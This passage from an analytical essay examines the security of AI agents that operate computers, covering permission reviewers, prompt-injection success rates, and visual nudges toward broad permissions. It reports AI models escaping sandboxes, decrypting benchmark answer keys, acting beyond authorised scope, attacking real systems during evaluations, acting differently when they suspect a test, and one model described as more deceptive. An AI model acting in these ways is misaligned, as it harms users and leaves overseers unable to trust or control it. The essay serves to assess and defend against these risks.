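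Few people seem to review that carefully, however. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

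### Limits the user never stated

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test where the danger was less obvious. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba. They gave the agents tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded what each reviewer did when its agent went beyond the permitted targets.

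| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The three products' rates are not directly comparable, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions. But no reviewer was significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

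The reviewers often lacked the information they needed. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of projects without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that, like this one, appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger AI model as the reviewer did not reliably help.

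When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same actions with an added sentence stating the limits, Claude Code's reviewer approved 8% of the forbidden ones, down from 67% in a repeat of the original test. It blocked 2% of the permitted actions, down from 42%. When the agents redid the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because its testers saw commands that were dangerous in almost any context, whereas deleting a file is harmful only if the file belongs to someone else. A user who reads the request carefully has an advantage over any automatic reviewer, since they may know whose files they meant. The user can give the software the same information by stating the limit at the start. For the receipt, they could write "fill in the form for £42.50, but don't submit it".

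### When someone deceives the approver

Both human and automatic approval depend on the user knowing what they want. In Anthropic's security exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into having Claude send out cloud credentials. The employee went along because they believed the task was legitimate, not because of approval fatigue, so they might well have approved each step even after reading it.

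Software that checks actions against the user's wishes has the same weakness. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing. A fraudster could similarly phone an employee, pose as the finance department and ask them to have their assistant claim £425. The confirmation request would show the £425 the employee expected.

Someone who has not heard the story, such as a manager who compares the claim with the receipt, could still catch the fraud. A fixed rule could also help, because it applies whatever the user believes. By August 2026, Anthropic had listed sending code or secrets to outsiders among the actions that auto mode should never approve, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule still depends on the reviewing model recognising the leak, and a persuasive fraudster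 might talk the user through changing modes.

### When the assistant chooses the permission

Sometimes the assistant itself answers a permission request. If an expenses site asks for access to a file while the user is away, the assistant may have to choose between sharing one receipt and sharing a whole folder. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a site displays such options affects the assistant's choice.

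The researchers built seven scenarios involving photos, files, location, mail and similar permissions. Each offered a minimum permission that was enough for the task, a broader one, and a refusal that would withhold access the task needed. They displayed these options in 11 ways. One was neutral, and nine steered the agent towards one of the three options by highlighting it, selecting it in advance, or both. The last added two confirmation dialogs to the minimum choice. With ten page layouts for each combination, this made 770 test cases.

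None of the pages contained an attack or a hidden instruction. But in the five scenarios that required a single permission, the models chose the minimum permission much less often when the page highlighted and preselected the broad option. GPT6-Luna, the one commercial model tested, fell from 88% on neutral pages to 40% on these pages. Of the two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 82% to 26% and Qwen3.5-9B from 72% to 12%.

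The models still completed 98% to 100% of the tasks on those pages. A user who checked only whether the assistant had filed the claim would therefore see nothing wrong, although the site might now have access to the whole folder.

Wang and colleagues compared four defences. The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed with only the minimum permission when the page highlighted and preselected the broad option:

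| Defence | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 12% | 40% |
| Instruction to grant the minimum | 68% | 22% | 56% |
| Model checks its own choice | 40% | 26% | 98% |
| Separate check against a fixed policy | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Mutual verification | 96% | 100% | 100% |

In mutual verification, the researchers' own method, the agent copies the options as text and proposes a choice. A second model then makes its own judgement. It sees the request and the text but not the screenshot, so highlighting and preselection cannot sway it directly. If the two disagree, both reconsider, and the second model has the final say. Auto mode takes a similar precaution by withholding Claude's explanations from the reviewing model.

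The fixed-policy check worked well on pages that favoured broad access but could make results worse on others. When the page had already selected the minimum permission, Qwen3.5-9B completed every task correctly without a defence but only 20% with the fixed policy. Extra confirmation dialogs also caused problems. With mutual verification, the models completed between 60% and 90% of those tasks correctly.

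The two scenarios that required a pair of permissions were much harder for the smaller model. In the neutral cases, Qwen3.5-9B never managed to both get the two permissions right and complete the task, and mutual verification did not improve that result. GPT6-Luna succeeded in every neutral case. Its success rate fell to 80% when the page highlighted and preselected broad access, and mutual verification brought it back to 100%.

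## How often assistants are led, or go, outside their limits

The more often assistants try to do something they shouldn't, the more an access scope, sandbox or confirmation has to withstand. Sometimes text that an attacker has put on the screen leads them to try. Assistants also overstep without an attacker, usually because the forbidden step would help them finish the task.

### Why injected instructions are hard to filter out of a screenshot

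A spam filter can search an email's text for suspicious phrases. A screenshot is made of pixels, so a filter first has to recognise the words in it, whatever their size or colour and whether they appear in a message, an advertisement or a photograph. An AI model may also read text too faint for the user to notice.

An assistant can recognise the words of an instruction more easily than it can tell whether the instruction is malicious. Screens are full of legitimate instructions, such as "Enter the code we sent you", and an assistant that ignored them all could not fill in a form. What makes an instruction malicious is who wrote it and what they want, and the pixels don't show either. In the merchant's email, "Forward this to accounts" could be helpful or part of a theft, depending on whose address follows.

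One defence is to train the model to treat text on the screen as information, not orders. To look for weaknesses, OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. When GPT-Red posed as a user trying to override higher-priority instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time. When the malicious instructions were in material the model received through a tool, such as an email or a web page, it failed 3.77% of the time. The higher figure is the relevant one for a screen-reading assistant, because injected instructions appear in the material it reads.

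Scanning adds a separate check of each screenshot. Google leaves its scan off in the shortest sample request in its guide and turns it on in a later flight-search example, so a developer can easily miss the option. Anthropic prefers to inspect material as it arrives, despite the delay, because a log examined afterwards would show only a successful, authorised action. The inspecting model can be smaller and faster than the one doing the task.

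A scanner also has to avoid false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one harmless screenshot in 1,000, and each task took 30 screenshots, it would interrupt about 3% of harmless tasks. Making the scanner less sensitive would reduce interruptions but let more attacks through.

### The 2025 tests

*OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025), one of several tests of computer-use security published that year, contains 150 tasks built on top of OSWorld. The tasks cover harmful requests from users, injected instructions and the model's own misbehaviour. The models tested were fairly vulnerable even to fixed injections, which the researchers did not adapt to the models' responses.

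Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) focused on instructions that an agent sees on the screen. Their benchmark, *VPI-Bench*, has 306 test cases on five web platforms. On some platforms, the instructions deceived agents operating a whole computer up to 51% of the time, and agents confined to a browser up to 100% of the time.

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) connected a virtual machine to working copies of websites, so that instructions injected into a web page could lead to damage on the desktop. Across 864 test cases, attacks succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator. Agents tried to follow the injected instructions more often than they succeeded, at rates as high as 92.5%, because some were not skilled enough to carry them out.

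A low attack success rate can mean that an agent resists attacks or that it tries to carry them out and fails. Such failures gave some protection in 2025, but that protection disappears as models get better at operating computers. The share of attacks an agent tries to carry out is therefore a better indicator of the risk from a more capable successor.

### Attack success rates in 2026

Newer tests often repeat an attack many times and let the attacker adapt. The results depend heavily on what the assistant is operating. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared two sets of results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking (extra reasoning before it answers), a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time.

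| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming test | 1 | About 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming test | 100, adaptive | 5–6% |
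| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's indirect injection test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's indirect injection test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's tests of injected material | Per attempt | 3.77% |

For Opus 4.6, the safeguards lowered the breach rate after 200 attempts by 21.5 percentage points, so they stopped about a quarter of the breaches that a persistent attacker would otherwise have achieved.

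The table combines results from different tests, so it does not show a steady trend. Opus 4.8 was breached about as often after 15 attempts as Opus 4.7 was after 100, but these figures come from two different tests run by Gray Swan, an AI security firm, and do not show that the newer model is weaker. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 is fairer because both took the same test.

The Decoder also reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, but it does not show that the success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). They were not a random sample, and attackers will look for methods the testers did not think of.

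In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every published injection test, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. However, it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model evaluated. A model that resists injected instructions can still be too willing to follow harmful ones from its user.

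### From one attempt to a hundred

The two figures for Opus 4.7 are harder to reconcile than they look. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 0.1% per attempt, this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, after 100 attempts. Anthropic reported 5–6%.

Rounding could explain the whole difference. "Roughly 0.1%" might be 0.055%, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would give 5.4%.

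Another explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose a test has 1,000 scenarios. In 920 of them no attack ever works, and in the other 80 each attempt has a 1.25% chance of success. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 0.1%. But after 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken about 57 of the 80 vulnerable ones, or 5.7% of the total. Uneven vulnerability always makes the result lower than the simple formula gives, because some of the extra attempts go to scenarios that have already been broken or never will be.

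Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an attacker who learns from each failure should do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first. The true figure therefore reflects effects that partly cancel out.

Single attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, yet in 21.4% of cases the attacker still failed after 200 attempts. If each attempt were independent and had the same 17.8% chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Rounding cannot explain the difference, so some situations must have been far more resistant than average. The pattern of vulnerability is worth studying because developers who knew which screens were resistant could let the assistant work there with fewer restrictions.

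### What a small rate means across millions of tasks

A success rate applies only when the assistant encounters an attack. For one-off attacks, the expected number of successes is:

tasks × share of tasks containing an attack × attack success rate

Suppose assistants copy receipts from ten million emails in a month, and one email in 10,000 contains a malicious instruction. The assistants would encounter 1,000 attacks. On average, one would succeed at a success rate of 0.1%, and 178 would at 17.8%. The share of emails that contain an attack matters as much as the model's resistance, but it is much harder to measure. That share also depends on the success rate, because criminals are more likely to attack when attacks are profitable.

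The success rate for a single attempt is the right measure for a fraudster who writes one message and sends it everywhere. Someone who wants a particular company's data can keep trying, so the success rate after 100 or 200 attempts is a better guide. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an assistant, so the first message they send to a victim may be the best of many attempts. That message may work on other users too, since they have the same model, so attacks on different users are not independent trials.

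These rates do not measure a user's chance of losing data. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments, not the probability of a breach in actual use. The login code leaves the computer only if the assistant accepts the instruction, the code is within its reach, and nothing else blocks the message. Access scopes and sandboxes address the last two conditions.

### Overstepping without an attacker

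Suppose the merchant's email is genuine, but the expenses site signs the user out and asks for a login code. The assistant notices that the messaging app is open, reads the code and signs in. The user may be pleased that the claim goes through, but they never gave the assistant permission to read their messages, and next time it may take a shortcut they would have refused.

Anthropic has also seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, look through a project's history to find the answers to a coding test, and recognise the benchmark they were taking and decrypt the answer key. Anthropic thinks weaker models are more likely to misread a situation, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid.

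*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic measures how often models go outside their limits. The Siren test gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness, and places something that would help with the task outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

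Rates are lower when they measure how often a model uses something from outside its sandbox rather than how often it looks outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). The two newer models are practically tied, since their rates differ by one scenario in 500. The large drop from 39% is probably also good news for users of Claude Fable 5.2, a more widely available version with the same underlying model.

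All these scenarios are designed to tempt the model, so the rates should be much higher than in ordinary work. The rates are most useful for comparing models and testing remedies. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures reduced how often a model reached outside its limits by up to 96%, which would take a model from 25% of cases to 1%. The measures they discuss include describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it a way to report a weakness. Some overstepping therefore seems to come from uncertainty about where the limits are, which agrees with what Yang and colleagues found when they stated a task's limits explicitly.

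OpenAI reports a similar improvement. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, it built a test to see whether a model would exceed its authorised scope when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The developer website Tenten reports that in a separate computer-use test, unintended behaviour fell from 22.0% with Sol to 2.4% with Astra.

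A few days after releasing the model, OpenAI qualified the results. It added an explanation of how the test relates to the model's training and to the incident, according to the change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The link to training matters because a model trained on similar cases may pass without having learned to respect limits more generally. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

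OpenAI planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A company can therefore go from 0% on one test to a model it will not release within a month. OpenAI found the problem before customers did, but a newer version of an assistant is not necessarily safer.

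### Incidents outside the test environment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations from the same outside partner. The evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions.

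Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. It missed the fourth because the search overlooked some tests with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated scan to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This second search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but this is not a failure rate, because in most of those transcripts the model had neither a reason nor an opportunity to break into anything. A meaningful rate would count only the occasions when it had both, and nobody knows how many there were. The search is better evidence of how easily such incidents can be missed, since the company was looking specifically for them in its own records and still missed one the first time.

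In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 put the alignment risk from Fable 5 at "very low". By September, after disclosing the incidents, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". That rating is still reassuring, but it is worse than July's, even though the test scores had improved.

### Models that suspect a test

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model detects it and behaves differently. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's evidence on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of simulated conversations and tasks. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real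 choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction cannot be taken for granted. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it believes that nothing it does is real.

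If suspicion makes the model behave better, simple arithmetic shows how far a test could mislead. The measured rate is an average:

measured rate = s × rate when suspicious + (1 − s) × rate when not suspicious

Here s is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test. If Mythos 5.2 never misbehaved when it was suspicious, and s were 43%, the 3.1% rate from the weakened sandbox would imply a rate of 5.4% without suspicion (3.1 ÷ 0.57). That would still be a great improvement on 39%. Under the same assumption, if s were 90%, the implied rate would be 31%, and most of the apparent improvement could be false.

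The 43% comes from the simulated audits, not the sandbox test, so neither calculation is an estimate for Mythos 5.2. They do show that test results need only a modest correction when suspicion is moderate, but that we can learn very little from a low rate when a model suspects nearly every test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

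The cybersecurity incidents are a reason to worry about the opposite effect. Evaluators told Claude that the setting was a simulation, and it attacked real systems. A model that mistakes a real bank page for a test page could do harm that no one would predict from laboratory results.

Correcting a model's mistaken belief that nobody could be hurt may not be enough either. In a separate incident in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), this did not lower the attack rate, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The mistaken belief therefore does not seem to explain the behaviour fully.

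Developers can reduce the uncertainty by making tests more like ordinary work, or by running the same task with and without signs that it is a test and comparing the results. A consistent difference would show the size and direction of the effect, both of which cheema finds missing.

### Better models or harder limits

Some of the evidence favours relying on better models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the model is much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to act outside its boundaries. OpenAI's computer-use results suggest that other defences may add less as models improve. Auto-Review, an automatic check on the agent's actions, reduced unintended behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 2.4% to 1.8% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Astra had a lower rate of unintended behaviour without the check than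 Sol had with it.

Assistants under hard limits, such as those that plan without seeing the screen or see only a masked version of it, also complete fewer tasks or take longer. Better training mostly avoids this problem. If a model hardly ever oversteps, a user may reasonably prefer the faster assistant without hard limits.

Supporters of hard limits can reply with Anthropic's point that the possible damage grows with access:

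expected harm = number of tasks × failures per task × average damage per failure

The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test is about 12.6-fold. If people respond by giving assistants 13 times as many tasks, or access that makes the average failure 13 times as harmful, the expected harm is slightly higher than before. Growth of that size is plausible. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access was now routine. In April 2026, it had held back Claude Mythos Preview because the possible damage was too great.

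Limits and training also fail in different ways. A company may replace the model behind an assistant several times a year, and the GPT-6.1 Astra episode shows that a replacement can be worse at staying within its task. A folder that the assistant can only read stays read-only through every update. But O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that sandboxes have weaknesses that are hard to anticipate, and that more capable models are better at finding them. Training therefore also helps protect the sandbox, because an imperfect sandbox will hold for longer if the model rarely tries to leave it.

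The case for a hard limit also depends on whether the task needs the access. Copying a receipt never requires the bank's website, so the user loses nothing by blocking it, and even a failure rate of one in a million would not be a reason to allow it. Blocking the mail program or the expenses form would stop the work, so there the user has to rely more on the model, and its failure rate matters a great deal. If Astra's 2.4% carried over to expenses claims, an employee who filed 50 a year would see about one unintended action annually, and a company with 10,000 such employees would see about 12,000.
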